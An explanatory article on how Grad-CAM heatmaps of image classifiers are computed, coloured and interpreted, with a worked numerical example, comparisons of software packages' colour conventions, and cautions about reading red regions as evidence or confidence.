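# How to read Grad-CAM heatmaps of image classifiers

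## Image classifiers, feature maps and saliency maps

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a heatmap over a picture to show which parts of it support a label that an image classifier might give. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "boxer" or "tiger cat". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks, the family of classifiers that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers have taken over since 2021, according to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). But Krishna and Kamath still teach Grad-CAM at the University of Washington (*Interpretability*, 2026), and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that build, refine or analyse maps of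 the same family, some of them for transformers.

### From a photograph to a class score

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate Grad-CAM with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. They ran it through VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The network gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" a much lower one. It computes these probabilities from the photograph by doing arithmetic on grids of numbers.

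The network receives the photograph as three grids of 224 by 224 values, one each for red, green and blue. Its first layer holds a set of filters. A filter is a small block of numbers, called weights, that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The total is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The totals from all positions form a new grid, called a feature map, which shows where in the image the pattern occurs. In an example from Li and colleagues, a filter five pixels wide and five high does 75 multiplications at each position (25 pixels in three colours) and turns a picture of 32 by 32 pixels into a feature map of 28 by 28 cells. Six filters would give six feature maps. Training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs fit the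 labels.

After filtering, the network sets negative values to zero, an operation called a ReLU, which Grad-CAM also applies at the end. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of feature maps, so it detects patterns made of simpler patterns. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Deeper maps are therefore coarser, and each of their cells depends on a wider patch of the photograph. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, each feature map is 14 by 14 cells. Neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, but each cell responds to a patch much wider than 16 pixels.

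In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied what feature maps respond to in a similar network, with 96 filters in its first layer and 256 feature maps in its fifth and last convolutional layer. For many of the maps, they collected the nine strongest responses across a large set of photographs. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and maps in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for whole objects, such as keyboards, or dogs in many poses. In the cat-and-dog photograph, some late feature maps would probably have high values around the dog's face and others around the cat. But feature maps have no labels, and guessing their meaning is risky. One fifth-layer map responded to nine patches that seemed to have little in common, but Zeiler and Fergus traced the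 response back to the pixels and found that it came from the grass in the background.

After the last convolutional layer, VGG-16 flattens the feature maps into one long list and passes it through fully connected layers. These layers don't preserve the spatial layout, because every output depends on every input. Selvaraju and colleagues take their maps from the last convolutional layer because its values still correspond to locations in the image and its patterns are close to objects and parts of objects.

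The final layer produces 1,000 numbers, one per class. Such a number is a class score, also known as a logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probability of class c is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

where $S_c$ is the class score and the sum runs over all classes. Take an invented network with three classes that scores "boxer" at 3, "tiger cat" at 2 and "airliner" at 0. The probability of "boxer" is 0.71. If the score for "tiger cat" now drops to 0, the probability of "boxer" rises to 0.91, although its own score has not moved. A probability therefore mixes the evidence for one class with the evidence for all the others. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked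 with class scores for this reason when they generated images to suit a class, and Grad-CAM starts from the class score too.

### Gradients

A high value in a feature map means that some pattern is present, but not necessarily that the pattern matters for the class in question. In an occlusion test, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. The strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability depended most on the wheel.

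The gradient is the usual tool for measuring how a class score depends on a feature map. The gradient of a class score with respect to an internal value is the change in the score per small change in that value. Suppose one cell of a feature map holds 2.0 and the score for "boxer" is 7.00. If raising the cell to 2.1 raises the score to 7.03, the gradient is about 0.3. A negative gradient would mean that raising the cell lowers the score. Because the network is, as Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* puts it, "a single differentiable score function" from pixels to class scores, an algorithm called backpropagation can work backwards from the chosen score and find all the gradients in one pass.

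A gradient describes the effect of small changes around the network's present state, so it may not predict what happens if the dog's whole head disappears from the picture. It also differs from a cell's contribution to the score. A cell with the value zero adds nothing to the score, but its gradient can be large because raising its value would raise the score. Eshghi and colleagues count this as a persistent weakness of gradient-based maps, which measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution.

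### Two meanings of saliency, and a loose use of "attention"

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, usually shown as colours, laid over an image. Higher numbers mark more important parts of the image. The term has two meanings, one for each kind of importance.

In research on human vision, a saliency map shows where people look, as recorded by eye trackers, or where a program predicts they will look. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) surveys such programs. In machine learning, a saliency map shows which parts of an image matter to a model's output. Simonyan and colleagues made one of the first by computing the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel and ignoring the sign. They considered a pixel salient if a very small change to it would change the score a lot. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists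 several other names for these maps, including "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map". Grad-CAM maps are saliency maps in the machine-learning sense.

Gaze maps and Grad-CAM maps are easy to confuse because both tend to look like soft blobs of colour over a photograph. This likeness was one reason van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues compared them in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They tracked the gaze of 45 people and compared the results with Grad-CAM maps from three networks, but warned that the two methods work in fundamentally different ways. A gaze map builds up over the time a person views the image, which was 150 milliseconds or three seconds in their experiment, while a network's calculation has no comparable timescale.

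People move their eyes because they see sharply only in a small central part of the visual field, but a convolutional network has no such limit and no gaze. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) point out that a standard convolutional network has no selective attention. Its filters pass over the entire image, and the areas that a heatmap leaves unhighlighted are processed just as much as the rest. Most authors, including Selvaraju and colleagues, still write about where a network "looks", "focuses" or "attends". Müller and colleagues do too, and they keep the term "attention map" for simplicity, with a warning. This wording does little harm if the reader takes "the network attends to the dog's face" to mean that the values computed around the dog's face supported the class score. Transformers make the vocabulary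 more confusing because, unlike VGG-16, they contain a specific operation called attention, which weighs parts of the input against one another.

Gaze is also an imperfect record of which parts of a picture people use. Müller and colleagues note that people can recognise the type of scene at a glance, before their eyes have moved. People's eyes also drift to faces and to the centre of a picture, and they look at places where an object might be but isn't. Some researchers therefore ask people to mark the important areas by hand instead of tracking their eyes.

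### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

An ordinary training label names the object in a photograph but doesn't give its location. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), presented at a conference in 2016, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) to recover the location from a network trained on such labels. CAM needs a network with only an averaging step and one layer of weights between the last feature maps and the class scores. It applies a class's weights to the feature maps and adds up the results, producing a grid whose cells sum to the class score, apart from a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Boxes drawn from these grids had an error rate of 37.1% on ImageNet's localisation test, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network whose training had included the locations. Most existing networks lacked the structure CAM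 needs, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove their fully connected layers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM made these changes unnecessary by computing the weights from gradients, which are available in any convolutional network, including VGG-16.

Grad-CAM also addressed a fault in the older pixel-by-pixel gradient maps. Krishna and Kamath teach that these maps are detailed but often noisy, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that they look nearly identical for different classes. For the cat-and-dog photograph, Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat and its map for "boxer" highlights the dog. The class that a map explains is called its target class, and it need not be the class that the network predicts. A map for "tiger cat" is therefore legitimate even though VGG-16 gave "boxer" the higher probability.

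### Faithfulness, human alignment and correctness

Someone who calls a heatmap "good" may be praising any of several things.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier used to compute the score. One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a pomeranian and a tennis ball. When the grey square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball". For most other positions of the square, the top label stayed "pomeranian". The network evidently relied on the face, so a map for "pomeranian" is faithful by this test if it highlights the face rather than the ball.

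Human alignment is how much the highlighted region overlaps the region people mark as important. One could ask volunteers to outline whatever shows that the cat-and-dog photograph contains a boxer, then compare their outlines with the "boxer" map. The result depends partly on how people indicate the important regions. Müller and colleagues found that, for pictures of single objects, Grad-CAM maps most closely matched the areas people had selected by hand. For landscapes, the match was equally poor whether the human maps came from gaze or manual selection. Both methods compare the map only with people's judgement, so a map could match perfectly and still misrepresent the network.

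Correctness is whether the predicted label is right, for one image or across a test set. In Molnar's chapter, VGG-16 wrongly labelled a photograph of an octopus "eel", with a probability of 70%. The copy of VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues used put the right label first for about 70% of ImageNet's validation images. Correctness is debatable for the cat-and-dog photograph, which contains two of the 1,000 classes, because a test that accepts only one answer would count the other as a mistake.

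A map can have one of these properties without the other. Molnar's chapter has a photograph of a dog beside a book, which VGG-16 labelled "greyhound". The Grad-CAM map for that label highlighted only the area of the book. Human alignment is clearly poor, but the map may be unfaithful, or the network may really have used the book. The chapter does not settle which, since there is no ground truth to check explanations against. A map can also be faithful and still look wrong to a person, because networks learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but fail where that correlation breaks. For example, a classifier that relies on the snow behind huskies can be right about every husky in its test set, and a faithful map for "husky" would then highlight the snow.

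## How a Grad-CAM map is computed and coloured

A Grad-CAM map begins as a small grid of numbers, one for each cell of the chosen layer. Software then rescales, enlarges and colours the grid to make a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues define the grid with two short formulas. The common software packages follow these formulas closely but differ much more in how they draw the result.

### From the class score to the raw map

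The user first picks a target class, usually the predicted one, as XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Grad-CAM* notes. Mapping only the predicted class can hide the fact that another class scored almost as high. In *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, an official example for the Keras software library, fchollet (2020) ran the Xception network on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network scored "chow", a breed of dog, at 4.61 and "Egyptian cat" at 4.38, which makes "chow" only about 1.3 times as probable. The code's default would draw a map for "chow" alone, but fchollet draws one for each class.

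The user also picks a layer, normally the last convolutional one. The network then processes the photograph once, which produces the feature maps and the class scores. From the target class's score, backpropagation finds one gradient for every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, so this step yields 100,352 gradients. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each feature map to get a single weight for that map:

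$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the map, and $S_c$ is the score of the target class. If the weight is positive, raising the map's values slightly would on average raise the score. Averaging discards the location of the large gradients, so the heatmap can show colour in the wrong places.

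Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results cell by cell. The sum is the raw map. A ReLU sets its negative values to zero:

$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

Most later methods in the family keep this weighted sum and change how they find the weights, according to Eshghi and colleagues. Ablation-CAM, for example, removes feature maps and measures the effect on the score.

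Some researchers start from the class probability and not the class score. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, did so for a classifier of brain scans. The choice changes the weights. By the rules of calculus, the weight of feature map $k$ becomes

$$P_c\left(\alpha_k^c - \sum_j P_j\,\alpha_k^j\right)$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of class $j$. The term in brackets is the target class's own weight minus the average weight across all classes, with likelier classes counting for more. The resulting map shows what favours the target class over its rivals, so it can differ from a map of the class score. fchollet avoids this by removing the softmax from the network's final layer before computing anything.

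### A worked example

Take an invented network whose last convolutional layer has only two feature maps, each with two rows and three columns:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients for $A^1$ are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the bottom row. They add up to 3.0, and dividing by the six cells gives a weight of +0.5. Suppose also the gradients for $A^2$ average −0.5.

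The top left cell of the raw map is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2. The cell below it is 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The same sum for the other four cells completes the raw map:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -1.5 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the ReLU, only the 2 and the 1 remain. Dividing by the largest value, which is 2, gives the grid that the software colours:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

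On the usual colour scale, this map has one red cell, one green cell and four blue cells. The four blue cells look identical, although their raw values were −0.5, −1.5, 0 and 0. The zero in the middle of the bottom row arose because both feature maps are 1 there and their contributions cancel. The zero in the bottom right corner arose because both feature maps are 0 there.

### Removing negatives and rescaling

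Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to remove negative values so that the map shows only what supports the target class. They argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. They tested this step on ImageNet's localisation task by keeping the cells above a threshold (15% of the map's maximum in their main experiment) and drawing a box around the largest connected patch. An answer counts as correct only if both the label and the box are right. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Because the classifier, VGG-16, mislabels about 30% of the images, even perfect boxes would not have brought the error much below 30%.

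The test measures how well a map finds objects, not how faithful it is. Selvaraju and colleagues also point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one of the classes, so the test hardly penalises a map that fails to tell classes apart. When they ignored the signs of the gradients, the error fell slightly, to 58.19%, but the maps looked a bit worse to them.

Not all software applies the ReLU by default. According to the *Layer Attribution* documentation for Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, the library's Grad-CAM function returns both positive and negative values by default. Users who want the original method have to turn on the `relu_attributions` option.

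Rescaling usually means dividing the grid by its maximum, as fchollet does. Multiplying every raw value in the worked example by ten would therefore produce the same picture. The colours show how cells rank within one map, not absolute amounts.

If no cell of the raw map is positive, every cell is zero after the ReLU. In *GradCam*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user reported such a map. The user was told that most of the gradients might be negative, perhaps because the output was saturated, meaning so close to its limit that small changes hardly moved it, and was advised to inspect the gradients and the feature maps separately. An entirely blue picture can therefore result from how the map is calculated, even when the network has recognised the object with near certainty.

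### When Grad-CAM equals CAM

For a class $c$, Zhou and colleagues define the CAM map as

$$M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

where $w_k^c$ is the learned weight that connects feature map $k$ to the class. The networks that CAM needs end in global average pooling, which averages each feature map, and one linear layer. Leaving out the constant term, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}^k\right)$$

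In such a network the gradients are easy to find. Raising one cell of feature map $k$ by a small amount raises the map's average by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w_k^c/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell. Averaging $Z$ equal numbers changes nothing, so

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\,M_{ij}^c$$

Grad-CAM's raw map is the CAM map divided by the number of cells, $Z$. The software cancels this constant factor when it divides the map by its maximum. If pooling is a sum rather than an average, as Zhou and colleagues write it, the weights match exactly. The only remaining difference is Grad-CAM's ReLU, which the CAM formula doesn't include.

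The worked example also shows the equivalence if the invented network ends in global average pooling and has learned weights of +3 and −3. Every gradient is then 3/6 = 0.5 for the first feature map and −0.5 for the second. The CAM map is (12, 6, −3) and (−9, 0, 0), which is six times the raw map. Its six cells average 1, which equals the class score, because three times the average of $A^1$ minus three times the average of $A^2$ is 4 − 3 = 1. In a network of this kind, the cells of the raw map add up exactly to the class score. VGG-16 has fully connected layers between its feature maps and the class score, so the cells of its Grad-CAM maps don't necessarily add up to the score.

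ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, end in global average pooling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that, at a ResNet's last block of layers, Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell without averaging the gradients. The averaging makes no difference there because the gradients within each feature map are all equal.

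### Enlargement

Each cell of VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the photograph. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge the grid, places each value at the centre of its square and gives every pixel in between a weighted average of the four nearest centres. In the worked example, a pixel halfway between the red cell and the green cell gets 0.75. The point where the four left-hand cells meet gets (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

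Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs because they are interpolated from a coarse grid of values. The interpolation doesn't use the photograph, so a blob's edge fades even where the object has a sharp outline. A warm region that seems to trace a dog's ear may get its shape from three or four grid values.

The coarse grid affects thin objects most. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the maps failed to highlight the bicycles in one photograph. They suggested that a 14 by 14 grid was too coarse to capture such thin shapes.

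Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues worked out how large an object must be for the map's peak to land on it. An object that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho H W$ cells of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. A tumour that fills 2% of a scan occupies about four cells of a 14 by 14 grid but only one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. After bilinear enlargement, the peak always lies at the centre of a cell, so it misses a small object that lies entirely between two centres, whatever the weights are. An object that spans two cells in each direction, or four in all, always contains a centre. In tests on brain scans and everyday photographs, they found the turning point between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

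Selvaraju and colleagues also offer a sharper picture called Guided Grad-CAM. They enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by a detailed gradient map from another method, Guided Backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes. But the stripes come from Guided Backpropagation, and the class-specific part of the picture is still as coarse as the original grid.

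When Captum enlarges the map for Guided Grad-CAM, it copies the nearest cell's value by default. This leaves visible blocks, which look cruder than a smooth blob but show the map's true resolution. The *Introduction* to pytorch-grad-cam, another PyTorch package, describes two optional kinds of smoothing under the heading "Smoothing to get nice looking CAMs". One combines the maps from six versions of the photograph, made by flipping it and changing its brightness, and tends to centre the map on the object. The other keeps only the main pattern in the weighted feature maps, which removes much of the noise. Both aim to fit the map better to the object, so a smoothed map may match human expectations more closely without being any more faithful to the classifier.

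### Choosing the layer

The same photograph, network and target class give different maps at different layers. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for "tiger cat" at many layers of VGG-16 and found that the shallower the layer, the less accurately its map located the cat. Shallow layers detect simple patterns, such as edges, that occur all over a picture. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but changed a lot wherever the network shrinks its grid. Maps from the last set of blocks located the cat and the dog correctly, but those from earlier sets did not.

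Selvaraju and colleagues judged these maps by eye, according to how well they covered the animal. A map from a shallow layer that misses the cat may still describe the network accurately, because at that earlier stage of the calculation the evidence for a cat may be scattered across edges and textures.

However, the coarse grids of deep layers can make localisation less accurate. Zhou and colleagues removed several layers from GoogLeNet, a network whose last grid is 7 by 7, to get a 14 by 14 grid. They then added a new convolutional layer and trained the network further. Localisation error, with a photograph counted as correct if any of five guesses was right, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. They attributed the original network's higher error to its coarse grid. That is plausible, especially since the modified network was worse at classification, but the added layer and extra training may also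 have contributed.

A map can also combine layers. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used their own method to weight the feature maps, then combined the deepest layer with one of medium resolution. Combining the layers made the map's peak fall inside the marked object more often, by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by one point for the largest.

Most software lets the user choose which layer to use. The pytorch-grad-cam guide suggests the last block for ResNets and the last layer of the convolutional part for VGG networks. If the user lists several layers, the package averages their maps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that neighbouring layers often have grids of the same size, so averaging may not add any detail. Captum recommends the last convolutional layer. In MathWorks' MATLAB example *Grad-CAM Reveals the Why Behind Deep Learning Decisions*, the function selects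 suitable layers automatically unless the user names them. Users who follow the documentation of different packages can therefore get different maps from the same network.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, instead of computing convolutional feature maps as VGG-16 does. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 patch tokens. Many vision transformers add a class token, which gathers information from the patch tokens. The final layer computes the class scores from this class token.

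To apply Grad-CAM, the software leaves out the class token and arranges the patch tokens by their original positions in the image, in 14 rows of 14. The first number of every token then forms one grid, the second forms another, and so on. These grids replace the feature maps, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

The choice of layer needs more care than in a convolutional network. If the class scores depend only on the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last block don't affect the scores, so their gradients are all zero and the map is too. The pytorch-grad-cam guide suggests a layer inside the last block, just before the attention step where the class token last receives information from the patches.

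In a transformer, a cell's position is also a less reliable guide to where its information came from. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values, while attention can carry information across the whole picture in one step. By the last block, the token for a patch of sky may hold information about the dog below it. Eshghi and colleagues therefore treat the switch from feature maps to tokens as a substantive change. Instead of following the Grad-CAM procedure, some methods for transformers build their maps from the attention weights between the class token and the patches, or trace the score back through the attention layers.

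### Colour scales and the overlay

The most common colour scale is jet. According to MathWorks, it runs from deep blue for the lowest value, through light blue, green and yellow, to deep red for the highest. Both ends are dark, so the strongest and weakest regions look much alike in a black-and-white print.

Other colour scales are also used. fchollet first displays the small grid in the default colours of the plotting library Matplotlib, which run from dark purple to yellow, and then draws the overlay in jet. MONAI's *Visualizations*, the documentation of a medical imaging library, describes a blending function that uses the hsv scale by default. This scale begins and ends in red, so the lowest and highest values can have the same colour. The function leaves values of exactly zero uncoloured.

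A saliency map can also be shown without colours. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people to predict which of two labels a classifier would give a photograph. Some participants saw saliency maps as jet overlays, and others saw photographs with the unimportant pixels blurred. The maps came from a method other than Grad-CAM. The choice of display made no significant difference to the results, but the task did not test whether people read the colours correctly.

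The last step blends the map's colours with the photograph. MathWorks draws the map at half opacity, while fchollet multiplies the map's colours by 0.4 and adds them to the photograph. Both methods let the photograph's own colours show through, so a ginger cat can look warmer than it would from the map's colours alone. Viewing the map and the photograph side by side avoids this.

The order of the steps also affects the colours. fchollet colours the small grid before enlarging it, so the enlargement mixes colours instead of numbers. Halfway between a red cell and a blue cell, this gives a dark purple that is not on the jet scale, whereas enlarging the numbers first would give green.

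### Reversed and altered colours

The colour that marks the evidence for a class can differ between kinds of map. The opening figure of Selvaraju and colleagues' paper shows several kinds for the cat-and-dog photograph. In the Grad-CAM panels, red marks the regions that support the class. The occlusion-test panels show how the score changes when part of the photograph is covered, with drops in blue and rises in red. Covering the cat lowers the score for "tiger cat", so the cat appears in blue. A reader who assumed that red meant the same thing in both kinds of panel would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on everything except the cat.

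In MONAI, the reversal affects Grad-CAM itself. After applying the ReLU and enlarging the map, the library's source code by default rescales it so that the largest value becomes 0 and the smallest becomes 1. In jet colours, the strongest evidence would appear blue. If a user passed the map straight to the library's blending function, the peak would get no colour because its value would be 0.

A heatmap's red and blue can also be swapped by accident. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, stores the heatmap's colours in the order blue, green, red by default, as does a copy of pytorch-grad-cam's drawing code on Hugging Face. Most programs expect red, green, blue, so the swap occurs if the user forgets the setting that corrects the order. The mistake may go unnoticed because the photograph underneath can still look normal.

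TorchCAM, another PyTorch package, makes a subtler change. It squares every value before colouring it (Fernandez, *Source code for torchcam.utils*), so 1 stays at 1 but 0.5 becomes 0.25. As a result, moderately important regions look cooler, and the warm region shrinks to the area around the peak.

The table shows the worked example under each of these conventions, with jet colours throughout. The Captum result is for a user who keeps the negative values and stretches the scale from the lowest value to the highest.

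| Software | What differs | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| fchollet | Nothing | red, green, blue | blue, blue, blue |
| Fernandez | Values squared | red, light blue, deep blue | deep blue, deep blue, deep blue |
| Captum | Negatives kept | red, orange, light blue | deep blue, turquoise, turquoise |
| MONAI | Scale flipped | blue, green, red | red, red, red |
| AiTLAS, colour order not corrected | Red and blue swapped | blue, green, red | red, red, red |

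All five pictures come from the same two feature maps and the same two weights. A colour bar beside the map shows which colour stands for high values, and a caption can add whether high values mean evidence for the class. If both are missing, a reader with access to the code can find the cell with the largest raw value and check its colour in the picture.

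## What warm and cool regions mean

Heatmaps often come with a simple key that overstates what the colours show: warm for what the classifier concentrated on, and cool for what it ignored. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a system in which a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, grades heatmaps from 0 to 5. The model's instructions describe blue, purple and dark areas as "regions of little to no attention". MathWorks also overstates what the colours show when it says that, in its example photograph of a golden retriever, the dog's upper face and ear "have the greatest impact on the classification".

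### The narrow reading of red

The red cell in the worked example had a raw value of 2, the highest in its grid. Red in any Grad-CAM map likewise means only that the weighted sum of the feature maps is larger there than anywhere else in that image, for the chosen layer and target class.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, tried to explain in one sentence what a value in a CAM map means. Their best attempt described it as a feature value from before the averaging and softmax steps, scaled between zero and the largest such value in the image. They found this "hardly communicable even to experts". They attributed the difficulty to the fact that the network never uses the rescaled values, which the software produces afterwards for the picture.

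A somewhat stronger reading is possible for networks that end in global average pooling. In these networks, the cells of the raw map add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so the reddest cell contributes more to the score than any other. But that cell may not have "the greatest impact on the classification", because the predicted label also depends on the scores of the other classes, and the retriever's face may raise several of them.

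### Equal reds, unequal evidence

Dividing by the maximum can give two photographs the same heatmap even when their class scores are very different. In the version of the invented network that ends in global average pooling, suppose a second photograph produces the same feature maps as the first at ten times the strength. The largest raw value rises from 2 to 20, and the class score from 1 to 10. A third photograph produces them at a hundredth of the first's strength, so the largest value is 0.02 and the score is 0.01. If the network has two other classes and both score 0, the target class has a probability of 99.99% for the second photograph and 34% for the third, though their heatmaps are identical.

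Intermediate shades are just as hard to compare across maps. A raw value of 1 is green in the worked example but would be deep blue in a map whose maximum is 20. Within a single map, one extreme cell can change the colors of the others. If the bottom right cell of the worked example held 40 instead of 0, the cells with 2 and 1 would both turn deep blue, with their values unchanged. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that outliers can make everything in a map seem about equally important.

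The colours discard the map's raw maximum, which can be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues used it in a test with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each photograph, a network proposed five classes, some of which were absent. If the maximum of a class's map fell below a threshold, the method rejected the class. Otherwise, the map's peak had to land on an object of that class to count as correct. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, against 60.30% for a rival method. These figures combine rejecting and pointing, so they don't show how well the maximum alone detects whether a class is present. The coloured maps alone wouldn't have helped with the rejections, since every map with a positive cell peaks at red.

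Software can make colours comparable between maps by using the same colour-scale limits for every map. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) does this for maps that show where a network recognises a concept. Users supply example images with and without the concept, and the software derives the limits from them. The same approach would work for Grad-CAM maps of one class from one network and layer, although weak maps would be almost entirely blue.

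Dividing the heatmaps for all classes by one shared maximum makes them comparable, but the values still only rank the regions. They don't show how much each region contributed to a class's probability, because the network adds up the evidence from all regions before it applies softmax, and the resulting probability doesn't split back into a sum of regional shares. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about CAM with two similar dog breeds, the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute, whose maps had similar values in similar places.

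### Red and confidence

Selvaraju and colleagues made an adversarial version of the cat-and-dog photograph, altering it too slightly for a person to notice but enough that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" from 0.1 to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat, respectively.

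"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" describes the maps as robust because they still found the animals in an altered image that had completely fooled the network. This helps someone who wants to locate dogs, but it looks more like a defect to someone who wants to know what the network concluded, because the map marks the dog whether the network considers a boxer fairly likely or practically impossible.

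Researchers have criticised Guided Backpropagation, which supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, for similar behaviour. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found that its maps stayed almost the same whichever class they chose. They proved that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, the method roughly reproduces the input image, whatever the class. They concluded that such maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also treats it as a problem that the maps stay the same when an adversarial alteration changes the predicted label.

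Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" mark different animals, so the method isn't just reproducing the photograph. Each map shows which regions support a class's score. That score can stay the same while the class's probability falls sharply, because the probability also depends on the scores of other classes. By the softmax formula, the probabilities for the altered image mean that the "airliner" score was about 46 higher than the "boxer" score. A large enough rise in the "airliner" score would produce this gap without any change in the "boxer" score.

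The published probabilities also show that the alteration moved the score for "boxer" from about 1.4 above the score for "tiger cat" to about 8.7 below it. At least one of the two scores must therefore have changed by about 5 or more. Both maps still marked the right animal, but they didn't track the prediction. Rescaling would have hidden even a tenfold drop in every value of a map. A map for "airliner", which Selvaraju and colleagues did not show, would have been more relevant to the network's actual answer.

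A shared scale can reveal such changes. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a badger so that a network labelled it "computer". They drew class activation maps (CAMs) for both labels, before and after the alteration, and divided all four by the same maximum. After the alteration, the main region for "badger" was visibly weaker and the region for "computer" was stronger.

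How much a Grad-CAM map changes when an image is altered also depends on the kind of alteration. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, tested a ResNet that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The map for the true class became strongly distorted when they changed every pixel slightly, but hardly changed when they altered a few pixels strongly. After the slight changes, the map for the wrong label also moved close to where the map for the right label had been. A network can therefore give the wrong label while the map for that label is red over the right object.

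Rescaling can even produce a red region for a class that isn't in the picture. In *Explaining decision of model from its prediction* (2021), a map for "teddy" marked a person in a photograph with no teddy bear, but only the bears in a photograph with both people and teddy bears. The person was apparently the closest match in the first photograph, and rescaling turns the closest match red even when it is a poor one.

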